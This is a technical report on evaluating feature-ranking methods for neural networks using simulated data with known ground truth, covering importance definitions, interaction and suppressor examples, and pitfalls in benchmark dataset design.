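# Comparing feature-ranking methods for deep learning against a known ground truth

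## What a feature ranking claims and what counts as the right answer

A feature ranking orders a predictive model's input variables from most to least important across a whole dataset. A hospital might rank the measurements that feed a model of patient survival, and a biologist might rank a thousand genes by how well their activity predicts a tumour's response to a drug. People use such rankings to drop inputs that add nothing, to decide which measurements are worth paying for, and sometimes to pick the next experiment. Ranking is harder for deep neural networks than for older models because a network spreads each input's influence over thousands or millions of internal weights, so no single weight gives the input's importance.

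Feature-ranking methods often disagree on the same data. One method scores each input alone against the outcome, while another scrambles one input of a trained network and records how much worse the predictions get. On an ordinary dataset, nobody can look up which ranking is right. In *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*, Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg (2017) compared ranking methods on four real datasets. Scoring each input alone did well on records of seriously ill hospital patients and on data about the popularity of news articles, but badly on a particle-physics dataset and on a dataset for predicting a song's release year from its sound. They suggested that in the two simpler datasets, the inputs that matter individually are enough to explain the outcome. They may well be right, but they inferred this from prediction error, and the hospital records come with no list of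 the inputs that truly matter.

Simulated data have a known ground truth, meaning the correct set or order of important features, because a researcher writes the rule that determines the outcome. The researcher draws the inputs at random, computes the outcome from the rule, and gives each ranking method only the resulting table. The same rule can yield different correct orders under different meanings of "important", so the researcher has to choose a meaning before marking any answer wrong.

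### Features, outcomes and trained networks

A prediction dataset is a table. Each row is one sample, such as a patient, and the columns hold the features (the inputs, written X1, X2 and so on) and the outcome Y that the model should predict. A neural network computes its prediction by passing the features through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Squared loss is the average of (Y − prediction)².

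A model that ignores every feature and always predicts the mean of Y has a squared loss equal to the variance of Y. So if Y has variance 1 and a feature lowers the loss to 0.6, that feature explains 40% of the variance. All scores in the worked examples are in units of explained variance.

The relevant loss is measured on held-out data, meaning samples not used in training. A large network can memorise chance patterns in its training data, including patterns in features unrelated to the outcome, which makes those features look useful when judged by the training loss.

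A feature ranking describes the whole dataset, whereas much of the work on explaining neural networks deals with single predictions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes global methods, which would give age one constant score in a model of intensive-care outcomes, from local methods, which would give age a different score for every patient. Age can matter a great deal overall and hardly at all for a patient of average age. Researchers sometimes turn local scores into a ranking by averaging their sizes over many samples, but the local scores for one patient are not a feature ranking.

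### Nulls, proxies, redundant pairs and interactions

Simulated data usually contain more than signal features and noise, because real data do. A null feature is independent of the outcome and of all the other inputs, so any credit it receives is an error. A proxy is absent from the true rule but correlates with a feature that is in it. For example, if a child's reading score depends on age alone, shoe size is a proxy that predicts the score well when age is not recorded but adds no information when it is.

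In a redundant pair, two correlated features both belong to the rule and largely duplicate each other. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) builds its redundant pairs by putting the average of the two features into the rule, so swapping them doesn't change the rule's output.

An interaction is an effect of two or more inputs that is not the sum of their separate effects. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) formally defines a function as an interaction if it is not a sum of functions of one feature each. In its house-price example, longitude and latitude are each weak predictors of price alone, but together with the other features they identify the location, which is a strong predictor. Distance from the ocean, by contrast, predicts price well on its own, but longitude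 and latitude can replace it.

### Four definitions of importance

A feature's score can depend on what is being measured. In predicting house prices, ocean proximity scores high on its own but low when scored by what it adds to the other features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give four definitions that distinguish such cases.

Take a set S of features. Let R(S) be the lowest average squared loss that any prediction rule could reach from those features in the whole population, and let R(∅) be the loss of the best constant guess. The predictive value of the set is

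v(S) = R(∅) − R(S).

For squared loss, this equals the variance of the best prediction from S. With p features in total, the importance of feature j is one of the following.

- Structural importance is 1 if no function of the other features equals the best prediction from all features, and 0 otherwise.
- Marginal importance is v({j}), the gain from using feature j and nothing else.
- Conditional importance is v(all features) − v(all features except j), the gain from adding j last. Leave-one-out refitting, which retrains the model without the feature, estimates this quantity.
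- Shapley importance is the sum, over every set S of the other features, of [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

The Shapley formula comes from game theory. It gives the average increase in v when feature j is added to the model, if the features are added one at a time in random order. The fraction in the formula weights each increase by the probability that exactly the features in S were added before j.

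Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use a three-feature example to show how much the definitions can differ. Z, W and U are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is Y = ZW + noise, a pure interaction. The three features are Z, W and Q = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) U, a proxy whose correlation with Z is ρ. U is not included as a feature.

Given Z alone, the best prediction of the signal ZW is Z times the mean of W, which is zero. W alone and Q alone also predict nothing, so all three marginal scores are 0. Z and W together predict the signal fully, and its variance is 1, so v(Z, W) = 1. The best estimate of Z from Q is ρQ, so the best prediction from W and Q is ρQW, and v(W, Q) = ρ². Z and Q without W predict nothing, so v(Z, Q) = 0. Each feature's conditional score is 1 minus v for the other two features, which gives 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. At ρ = 0.9, these scores are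 0.19, 1 and 0.

The rule ZW treats Z and W alike, but conditional importance gives W a score more than five times that of Z. Z scores lower because Q can largely replace it, while no other feature can replace W.

The Shapley scores (calculated here) come from the same values of v. Q raises v only in the order W, Q, Z, which is one of six possible orders. It raises v by ρ² = 0.81 there, so its score is 0.81/6 = 0.135. Z raises v by 1 when only W comes before it (one order in six) and by 0.19 when it comes last (two in six), so its score is 0.23. W gets the remaining 0.635. Q therefore receives more than half as much credit as Z, even though the rule does not use Q.

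Redundant features can reverse a ranking, depending on whether each feature is scored alone or by what it adds to the others. For example, adding a weak independent feature to the paired design of Yasenov and Adams-Cohen at correlation 0.9 gives Y = (X1 + X2)/2 + 0.3·X3 + noise, where every feature has variance 1 (calculated here). The average of the pair has variance (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/4 = 0.95. The best prediction of that average from X1 alone is 0.95·X1, which explains 0.95² = 0.9025. X2 then adds only 0.0475, less than the 0.3² = 0.09 that X3 explains whatever else is in the model.

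| Data | Feature | Structural | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = ZW + noise | Z | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| | W | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.635 |
| | Q (proxy of Z) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Y = (X1 + X2)/2 + 0.3·X3 + noise | X1 | 1 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.475 |
| | X2 | 1 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.475 |
| | X3 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

X3 ranks last by a factor of ten in marginal importance but first in conditional importance, so two methods could return these opposite rankings and both be correct.

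Researchers disagree about whether a proxy deserves any credit. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) take two normal features that correlate at 0.6, only one of which enters a linear rule, and show that the other, the proxy, still gets a nonzero Shapley score. With a coefficient of 1, we calculate the split as 0.82 to 0.18. The proxy explains 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance alone and adds nothing once the other feature is included, so its score is the average of 0.36 and 0. Reyero Lobo and colleagues regard that 0.18 as a potential false discovery. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen in effect reply that Shapley importance is meant to share credit with proxies, and that doing so is no error when the method's target includes it. For a reader who wants the list of features in the rule, Reyero Lobo and colleagues are right,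 and Shapley scores are unsuitable.

All the scores except the structural one depend on v alone, so they can miss some forms of dependence. Squared loss captures changes in the average outcome but not in its spread. In Y = ZW + noise, a large value of Z leaves the expected outcome at zero but makes extreme outcomes more likely, so Z and Y are dependent even though the marginal importance of Z is 0. *xplainfi* (2026), the paper for an R package of importance methods, gives another reason not to treat loss-based scores as general measures of dependence, which is that each score measures predictive importance under one particular way of interfering with a feature, such as permuting it or refitting the model without it.

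A ranking also doesn't show why a feature got its score. König and colleagues compare two datasets. In one, Y = X1 + X2 with independent features. In the other, the features have a correlation of 0.5 and Y has an added term, √6·X1·X2. In both, each feature alone explains half the variance and the two together explain all of it. In the second dataset, the interaction adds as much explained variance as the overlap between the features removes. Every importance score built on v is identical across the two datasets, so even a perfect ranking would not reveal that one of them contains an interaction.

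### Suppressor variables

Proxies predict the outcome but are not part of the rule. Suppressor variables improve the prediction even though they carry no information about the outcome on their own. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. A signal s and a disturbance d are independent, one instrument records x1 = s + d, another records x2 = d, and the outcome is y = s. Subtracting the suppressor x2 from x1 recovers the outcome perfectly.

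Suppose s and d are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The best constant guess then has loss 1 (all values in this example are calculated here). Using x2 alone leaves the loss at 1, because d is independent of s, so x2 has marginal importance 0. With x1 alone, the best prediction is x1/2, and the error s − (s + d)/2 = (s − d)/2 has variance 2/4 = 0.5, so x1 has marginal importance 0.5. Using both features reduces the loss from 1 to 0. A feature's conditional importance is this reduction of 1 minus the other feature's marginal importance, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 for x1 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for x2.

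A stronger disturbance widens the gap between the definitions. If d has variance 9, x1 alone explains only a tenth of the outcome's variance. The marginal importance of x2 is still zero, but its conditional importance rises to 0.9, nearly as high as that of x1, which contains the whole signal.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) argue that a correct ranking should not include x2, because a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the outcome. They build their benchmark on that condition. They worry that readers will misinterpret rankings that include other features. Suppose a blood marker would indicate a disease perfectly if its baseline didn't differ between men and women, and the disease is equally common in both. A good model will subtract the sex-specific baseline.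 A clinician who sees sex near the top of the ranking may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The perfect model above outputs x1 − x2 = s, which is independent of x2. The model subtracts x2 only to remove it from x1. They list the shuffle test (which permutes one feature's values and measures the rise in loss) and Shapley values among the methods that give credit to suppressors.

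The condition set by Wilming and colleagues has a serious drawback, because it can exclude features that determine the outcome only in combination. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, recall a standard counterexample. Two fair coins are each coded as 0 or 1, and Y is 1 when exactly one coin shows 1. Each coin alone is independent of Y, but together they determine it completely. Under the condition, neither coin may count as important, so the correct ranking is empty. The benchmark of Wilming and colleagues avoids this problem because its data are linear by design, but the problem remains for networks trained to find interactions.

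Some critics accept that scoring features one at a time is not enough, including Martin and Haufe (2026), who look in *cc-Shapley* for a definition that credits interactions but not suppressors. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Ordinary Shapley values for carbohydrates come out negative, as if a large breakfast lowered the risk of diabetes. This happens because a large breakfast is another possible explanation for a high reading, so the reading is weaker evidence of diabetes. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, and holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes.

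Their remedy computes the Shapley formula as if someone had set the other features by hand instead of observing them, so the breakfast gets no credit. This requires knowing the causal diagram, which hardly anyone knows except whoever wrote the simulation.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues take the conditional view. They propose, as a minimal requirement, that a feature has zero importance if and only if it is independent of the outcome given all the other features. By that standard, x2 and both coins are important, but a proxy that duplicates part of a signal is not.

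The breakfast case shows why this reply matters in practice. Carbohydrates contribute a variance of 0.4² × 25² = 100 to the glucose reading, exactly as much as the remaining noise (calculated here from Martin and Haufe's standard deviations of 25 and 10), so a doctor who asks about breakfast halves the nuisance variance in the test. It would be wrong to tell that doctor the question is unimportant, and just as wrong to publish breakfast as a correlate of diabetes. The requirement of Wilming and colleagues guards against the second mistake, but it is too narrow as a general definition of the right answer for models that can learn interactions.

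### What a network relies on and what the data contain

All of these definitions describe the population from which the table was sampled, not a particular network. A shuffle test instead measures how much one trained network depends on a feature. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) calls the population quantity statistical importance and the quantity for a fitted model algorithmic importance.

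Duplicated columns show the difference between a feature's importance to a network and its importance in the data. Raskutti and colleagues let x1 and x2 hold the same number, which is also the outcome. One network might compute x2 and another (x1 + x2)/2. Both predict perfectly on every row of the table and on every future row from the same source. Shuffling x1 does not affect the network that computes x2, so that network's reliance on x1 is 0. The averaging network's error becomes half the difference between two unrelated values, and its loss rises from 0 to 0.5 (calculated here, taking the variance of x1 as 1). Both reliance values are correct for their networks, but neither measures the importance of x1 in the data, where its marginal importance is 1 and its conditional importance is 0.

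Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use the distinction to separate two kinds of error. Model error is the gap between a population score and the score from a fitted model. A linear model, for instance, cannot capture a curved effect however much data it gets. Estimation error is the gap between the fitted model's true score and its estimate from a limited sample. Either error can make a ranking on simulated data wrong, but evaluating the same model on more samples reduces only estimation error.

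Model error can also make a model depend on a redundant feature. In another example from Raskutti and colleagues, x1 is uniform between −1 and 1, and both x2 and the outcome equal x1². A flexible network doesn't need x2, because it can square x1 itself. A linear model needs x2 and gets nothing from x1, which has no linear relation to its own square. A LASSO (linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to zero) and a deep network can therefore rank x1 and x2 in opposite orders, with each ranking correct for its own model.

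Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tried both kinds of answer on real tabular data. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to a US health survey of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. A version of Shapley values that breaks the correlations between features correctly gave body mass index no credit, since the model did not use it. A version that keeps the correlations gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with waist circumference and the other features. That credit does not help describe the model's formula, but it can reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute through correlated features even after the attribute itself is removed.

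They then matched each version to a task. For a model of loan defaults, they let hypothetical applicants reset up to ten of their worst-scoring features to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when the applicants chose features using the scores that break correlations. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model that score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is reset to its mean.

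The gene experiment is more informative because the answer was not built into the score. Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and made the outcome the sum of those 40 plus noise. When applied to a LASSO, scores that keep the correlations between genes recovered more of the 40 at each position in the list. A LASSO tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so a score that follows the model faithfully inherits its arbitrary picks. When Chen and colleagues replaced the LASSO with an elastic net, a related method, the model itself spread weight across correlated genes.

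### Matching the definition to the question

A model's reliance on each feature is the right quantity for a bank that must tell an applicant why its model refused a loan, for an engineer looking for a column to delete from a running system, and for anyone checking whether a network depends on an irrelevant feature. It is the wrong quantity for a biologist, who does not care which of many equally good models training happened to produce.

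For questions about the data, the choice of importance measure depends on how the answer will be used. Marginal importance suits screening a long list of candidates, judging a cheap measurement that will be used alone, or finding a substitute for an unavailable feature. Conditional importance suits deciding whether to buy one more measurement when the others are already in hand, or whether to drop one. Du and colleagues recommend measures of this kind for selecting and compressing feature sets. Shapley importance suits several correlated readings of the same thing, such as overlapping questionnaires, where dropping any one loses little information but it would be wrong to conclude that none of them matters. Structural importance shows whether a variable belongs in the signal at all, but not how large its contribution is.

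None of these scores measures the effect of changing a feature in the world. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a chain in which X causes M and M causes Y. Once M is included as a feature, X has conditional importance 0, even though intervening on X would change Y.

They also conclude that researchers should not benchmark methods against one another unless the methods target the same notion of irrelevance. Taken literally, that would rule out comparing a t-test with a trained network, which practitioners need to do because they have to choose between them. A simulation can allow the comparison by checking each method against both the quantity it estimates and the quantity the user wants. On Y = ZW + noise, a correlation score that scores all three features zero passes the check against marginal importance perfectly but fails the check against structural importance, so it is unsuitable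 for finding Z and W.

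## Building test data with a known answer

Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg built two simulated datasets for *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*. The rule that generates each dataset is short enough that a reader can work out by hand which features matter, how much they matter, and how well the best possible model could predict.

### Two simulations with 40 inputs

Each dataset has 10,000 samples and 40 inputs, x1 to x40, all independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The first 20 inputs affect the outcome. The other 20 are null features.

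In the dataset called "No Interaction", the outcome is

y = x1·z1 + x2·z2 + … + x20·z20.

Each z_d is a random switch, redrawn for every sample, that equals 1 with probability q_d = 1 − 0.05(d − 1) and 0 otherwise. So x1 always counts, x2 counts in 95% of samples and x20 in only 5%. A ranking method gets the inputs and y but not the switches. The true order is x1, x2 and so on down to x20, followed by the nulls in any order.

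The "Interaction" dataset applies the switches to products of neighbouring inputs:

y = x1·x2·z1 + x3·x4·z3 + … + x19·x20·z19.

Here the probability falls from 1.0 for the first pair to 0.1 for the tenth, in steps of 0.1. The two features in each pair have the same role, so the true ranking is ten tied pairs followed by 20 tied null features.

The switches are the only source of noise. Since the inputs carry no information about them, even a perfect model makes errors. The best guess for x_d·z_d is its average over the switch, q_d·x_d, so the best predictor for "No Interaction" is the sum of the q_d·x_d. Each term x_d·z_d has mean 0 and variance q_d, because it equals x_d in a fraction q_d of the samples and 0 in the rest. The terms are independent, so their variances add up (calculated here):

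- The variance of y is the sum of the q_d, which is 1 + 0.95 + … + 0.05 = 10.5.
- The variance of the best prediction is the sum of the q_d², which is 7.175.
- The ceiling on R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains, is 7.175/10.5 ≈ 0.68.

The product of two independent standard normal variables also has variance 1, so the same steps work for "Interaction". The variance is 5.5 for y and 3.85 for the best prediction, which gives an R² ceiling of 0.70. A network with a held-out R² of 0.68 or 0.70 on these datasets has therefore done as well as any model can.

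In "No Interaction", the effects add and the inputs are independent, so the marginal, conditional and Shapley importance of x_d all equal q_d², which is 1 for x1 and 0.0025 for x20. In "Interaction", every input has marginal importance 0, but each member of a pair has conditional importance q² and Shapley importance q²/2.

### What a single feature can show

A method that scores features one at a time can find a feature only if that feature, by itself, is related to the outcome. The simplest such relationship is a linear correlation. In "No Interaction", the correlation between x_d and y is q_d/√10.5, which is 0.31 for x1 and 0.015 for x20.

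Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, built classification datasets in which the informative features mostly lack that trace. In the four with simple geometric rules, every feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is a positive or negative label. In RING, a sample is positive when the point (x0, x1) falls in a ring around the centre of the unit square:

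|√((x0 − 0.5)² + (x1 − 0.5)²) − 0.35| ≤ 0.1151.

The ring covers half the square. It is symmetric, so high values of x0 are no more likely to be positive than low ones, and the linear correlation is 0. The proportion of positives still changes along x0 (calculated here), from zero near the edges to about 80% at 0.27 and 0.73 and 46% in the middle. The best prediction from x0 alone explains 15% of the label's variance. Passemiers and colleagues also note that a single feature leaks information about the label. Mutual information, a score that detects any dependence between two variables, can find each feature on its own.

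The products in "Interaction" leave a weaker signal in single features. As in the ZW example, the average of y stays at 0 whatever the value of any one feature, and only the spread changes. Given x1, the variance of y is x1² + 4.5, which is 4.5 when x1 is 0 and 8.5 when x1 is 2 (calculated here). The correlation between x1² and y² would be about 0.14, against a typical chance value of 0.01 for a null feature in 10,000 samples. A one-feature test could therefore find the strongest pair, although an ordinary correlation cannot.

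XOR, short for "exclusive or", leaves nothing. A sample is positive when

(x0 − 0.5)(0.5 − x1) ≥ 0,

which happens when one of the two features is above 0.5 and the other below. As in the two-coin example, each feature alone is independent of the label, because exactly half the samples are positive at every value of it and a yes/no label has no spread apart from that proportion.

| Data | Linear correlation with the outcome | Average outcome along one feature | Distribution of the outcome along one feature |
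|---|---|---|---|
| "No Interaction" | Present | Changes | Changes |
| RING | Zero | Changes | Changes |
| "Interaction" | Zero | Constant | Changes, in spread only |
| XOR | Zero | Constant | Constant |

Converting a numeric outcome to a yes/no one can accidentally move a dataset down this table. Raskutti and colleagues include both kinds of interaction in a suite of ten rules: sums of products of normal features, and a parity rule that reduces to XOR when the features come in pairs. They list the parity features as marginally null and the product features as relevant in every sense. These labels are correct when the outcome is a number. For nine of the ten rules, they also generate a yes/no version, using the rule's value as the log-odds of a positive. In that version, the product features also become marginally null, because each product is symmetric around zero and the chance of a positive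 is one half at every value of any single feature (calculated here). Turning "Interaction" into a classification task by asking whether y is above zero would hide its features in the same way.

The opposite accident happens in the combined datasets of Passemiers and colleagues. In RING+XOR, a sample is positive if it meets either of two conditions on separate pairs of features. The ring is narrower, with 0.0704 in place of 0.1151, and the XOR condition becomes

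(x2 − 0.5)(0.5 − x3) ≥ 0.0337.

The stricter thresholds keep positives at about half the samples. But a sample whose x2 lies within 0.067 of the middle can no longer meet the XOR condition, because x3 would have to lie outside the unit interval. The proportion of positives therefore rises from 31% in the middle of x2's range to 61% at the extremes (calculated here). A nonlinear one-feature score can detect that difference, so a method's success on the XOR part of this dataset is weaker evidence that it can find an interaction than success on XOR alone.

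RING+XOR+SUM has the same leak. It tightens the ring to 0.0479 and the XOR threshold to 0.0598, and also labels a sample positive if x4 + x5 + noise ≥ 1.4074, where the noise has standard deviation 0.2. Both x4 and x5 correlate linearly with the label.

### Samples and null features

Chang and colleagues use 250 samples per feature. Passemiers and colleagues fix the number of samples at 1,000 and repeatedly double the number of features up to 2,048, about two per sample. They also repeat the test with 250 and 500 samples. The informative features stay just as informative, but they must be ranked above more null features, some of which appear informative by chance.

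With 10,000 samples and 20 null features, the largest chance correlation between a null and the outcome is typically about 0.02 (calculated here). In "No Interaction", the true correlation of x20 is 0.015, so even a method perfectly suited to the data will often rank a null above it. By the same calculation, the largest chance correlation is about 0.11 with 1,000 samples and about 2,000 nulls.

Some designs make the relevant features even harder to identify. *Synthetic Data for Feature Selection* (Kamalov, Sulieman and Cherukuri, 2022) models its datasets on electronic circuits. Its ANDOR dataset has 100 binary features and 50 samples, and the outcome is 1 when X1 and X2 are both 1 or X3 and X4 are both 1. If each feature is a fair coin flip, a relevant feature has a correlation of 0.38 with the outcome, while the highest chance correlation among the 90 irrelevant features is about 0.37 (calculated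 here). In the paper's 20-sample version, that chance correlation rises to nearly 0.6.

In an XOR task, the candidates are pairs of features, and only one pair is correct. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (2026) uses 500 samples with 50 binary features, two of them informative, so there are 1,225 possible pairs. With 2,048 features, there are about 2.1 million.

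Most of these papers report results for several sample sizes, which is necessary because a single size can make a method look misleadingly good or bad. In *Performance comparison of linear and non-linear feature selection methods*, ordinary linear regression scored 0.09 out of 1 at recovering the true features from 200 samples and 0.58 from 5,000, at the lower of two noise levels. The nonlinear methods' scores hardly changed.

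### Correlated inputs

Chang and colleagues argue that their ranking method handles correlated features better than LASSO does, but neither of their simulations can test this because all 40 inputs are independent.

To make ranking harder, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen include redundant pairs and signal-proxy pairs in their data, along with null features. The features within each pair have a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. Different pairs are uncorrelated, so each pair contributes separately and the true scores remain manageable to calculate.

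Correlation also makes interactions easier to detect from a single feature. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) generates data with separate settings for feature correlation and interaction strength. When the features are independent, a product term doesn't affect the average outcome along either feature. But if two standard normal features have correlation ρ, the average of X2 given X1 is ρ·X1, so the average of X1·X2 given X1 is ρ·X1², a U-shaped curve. This curve explains 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²) of the product's variance, which is 40% at ρ = 0.5 and 90% at ρ = 0.9 (calculated here). Raising the correlation to make a test harder can therefore allow methods that look at one feature at a time to detect the interaction. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen avoid this in their pure interaction rule by multiplying only features from different, independent pairs.

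The ANDOR dataset shows how correlation between features can invalidate an answer key. For each of the four relevant features, Kamalov and colleagues add a redundant one that is its exact negation, and they count only the originals as correct. The data contain no information about which of the two the rule used, so a method that picks the negations has made no mistake that better statistics could fix. Because either one can replace the other perfectly, all 100 features have conditional importance 0, and the list of relevant features is empty even under the structural definition. Two more features copy the outcome with 30% of the values flipped. Their correlation with the outcome is 0.40, slightly above that of any relevant feature (calculated here), so a test that scores features one at a time should rank them first.

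Passemiers and colleagues handle the problem in their fifth dataset by keeping two lists of correct features. They generate the data from a network of causes and effects. The first list contains the seven features that cause the outcome, and the second contains 81 because it also includes features correlated with the outcome through a common cause. A method can do well on one list and badly on the other.

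### Noise, variances, column order and fresh draws

Noise limits how accurately any model can predict, and a designer can usually choose its level directly. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen add independent noise with a quarter of the signal's variance, so the best possible R² is 0.8. RING and XOR have no noise, so a perfect model would classify every sample correctly. In the simulations of Chang and colleagues, q_d sets both a feature's importance and the noise it adds, so raising the noise also changes the true scores.

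Since the rule is known, the highest achievable accuracy should be calculated from the rule, not estimated from a trained network. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tests explanation methods on three rules that assign samples to the class with the highest score after adding noise. On the interaction rule, Katakam's network classifies 84% of held-out samples correctly. He considers the remaining errors irreducible because the network classifies all its training samples correctly. But a network that fits every noisy training label has memorised some of the noise, which can lower its accuracy on new samples. He could have found the true maximum by counting how often the noise-free rule's labels match the noisy ones.

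Several other details of a dataset can reveal which features are relevant, including variance. Passemiers and colleagues give relevant and irrelevant features the same variance, so that no method can tell them apart by how much they vary. The parallel-resistor dataset of Kamalov and colleagues does not do this. Its five relevant features have standard deviations from 1 to 5, while half of the irrelevant ones are uniform between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Deleting the least variable columns would therefore remove that half without using the outcome.

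Column order can also leak the true ranking. The inputs in "No Interaction" are numbered by importance, so a broken method that gave every feature the same score would return the exact true order if the software broke ties by column number. To prevent this, Passemiers and colleagues shuffle the columns in every cross-validation fold, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen randomly reassign the columns' roles in every repetition.

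It also matters whether each repetition uses new data. Chang and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation, which trains on a different 80% of the same 10,000 samples each time. Any two training sets share three quarters of their samples, so a null feature that correlates with the target by chance tends to do so in all five runs. The spread across folds therefore understates how much the results would vary on new data. Drawing a new dataset each time avoids this. Katakam does so four times, training a new network for each. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do so 50 times for each setting, and also estimate the scores on 2,000 separate samples.

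### Using the rule in place of a trained network

Even with well-designed data, if a shuffle test on a trained network ranks the features wrongly, the test may be at fault, or the network may never have learned the rule.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) address this by pairing each synthetic tabular dataset with a neural network whose weights they set by hand or by a fixed procedure, so that it computes the rule exactly. Each pair isolates one behaviour, such as a feature whose weight depends on the value of another, much as a unit test in software checks one function. For comparison, they also train ordinary networks on the same data. They test methods that score single predictions, but the argument also applies to ranking features across a whole dataset.

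Testing on the exact networks revealed a bug in Captum, a widely used library. One rule includes features that have no effect on the predicted class. DeepLIFT, a method that explains a prediction by comparing it with the one for a baseline input, should score those features zero. With Captum's default settings, DeepLIFT's error on the hand-built network averaged 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to 0. On the trained networks, the same default settings had produced an error of only 0.002, so a benchmark built on trained networks alone would probably have missed the bug.

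Results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. On a rule where one feature cancels the effect of another, DeepLIFT's error was 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.061 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that their network cancels features by switching off internal units, which blocks the signal that methods like DeepLIFT trace backwards, whereas trained networks spread the cancellation over many units. If so, the higher error comes from how they wired the network.

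The weakness doesn't affect methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, such as the shuffle test. These methods give the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function, whatever their wiring, so the tester can skip the network and use the rule itself. Raskutti and colleagues do this for most of the methods in their suite. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, runs his tests on both the true function and fitted models. His method for finding interactions recovered them exactly on the true functions, but on fitted models, between 86% and 91% of the pairs it ranked highest were real. Since the method was the same in both runs, the drop came from the models or from the data used to train them.

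Katakam tries a simpler remedy, scoring explanations only on samples the network classifies correctly, because the network may have used other features on the rest. This removes about 16% of the held-out samples under his interaction rule. It helps less than using the rule, since a network can classify a sample correctly using the wrong features.

On "No Interaction", the exact model is the sum of the q_d·x_d, and a tester can run a shuffle test on it before running one on a trained network. Methods that fit their own model, such as LASSO and random forests, don't allow this substitution, so a tester can only compare their held-out R² with the ceiling. This check is coarse because a model can come within a point or two of the ceiling and still give no information about the bottom of the ranking. A model that ignored the five weakest informative inputs in "No Interaction" would lose only 1.3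 percentage points of R², and one that missed the weakest pair in "Interaction" would lose 0.2 (calculated here).

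## Marginal tests, one feature at a time

A marginal test scores a feature using only that feature's column and the outcome. To rank 40 features, a researcher runs the test 40 times and sorts the scores, without training a network. Adding a feature never changes another feature's score. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) recommend running such a ranking as a baseline for later methods, even when nobody needs scores for individual features.

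### Correlation, the F-test and the t-test

Pearson correlation measures how closely a feature and the outcome follow a straight line. The calculation subtracts each column's mean, multiplies the two deviations in every row, averages the products and divides by both standard deviations. The result, r, lies between −1 and 1. Its square is the share of the outcome's variance that a straight-line fit on that feature alone explains.

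The F-test starts from the same number. The Python library behind scikit-learn's *f_regression* computes r for each feature, then converts it to

F = (n − 2) · r² / (1 − r²),

where n is the number of samples. It then converts F to a p-value, the probability of an F at least this large if the feature and the outcome were unrelated.

For a yes/no outcome, the usual choice is the t-test. It subtracts the feature's mean among the negatives from its mean among the positives and divides by the standard error of that difference. In the standard version, which assumes equal variances, t² equals the F from coding the outcome as 0 and 1, so ranking by |r|, |t|, F or p-value gives the same order. *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* uses the t-test's p-value as its "marginal" baseline for yes/no outcomes and the Pearson correlation for numeric ones.

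Sorting by r instead of its absolute value does change the order, because strong negative features go to the bottom. Neither of the two simulations by Chang and colleagues would expose this mistake, because every effect in "No Interaction" is positive and "Interaction" has no linear effects.

Sorting by p-value can also fail when the sample is large. With 100,000 samples of "No Interaction", the p-values of the 13 strongest features are too small for ordinary floating-point numbers and round to zero (calculated here), so those features tie. Sorting by F avoids these ties.

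### The detection limit in "No Interaction"

In "No Interaction", the true correlation of x_d with y is q_d/√10.5. A null feature's sample correlation varies around 0 with a standard error of 1/√n, or 0.01 with 10,000 samples, so chance alone can rank a null feature above the weakest informative ones. The table shows the effect on the ranking. All the numbers were calculated for this report, with F and p taken at the true correlation.

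| Feature | q | Correlation with y | F | p-value | Chance of ranking above all 20 nulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.00 | 0.309 | 1,052 | below 10⁻²⁰⁰ | ~100% |
| x10 | 0.55 | 0.170 | 297 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | ~100% |
| x18 | 0.15 | 0.046 | 21 | 0.000004 | 99% |
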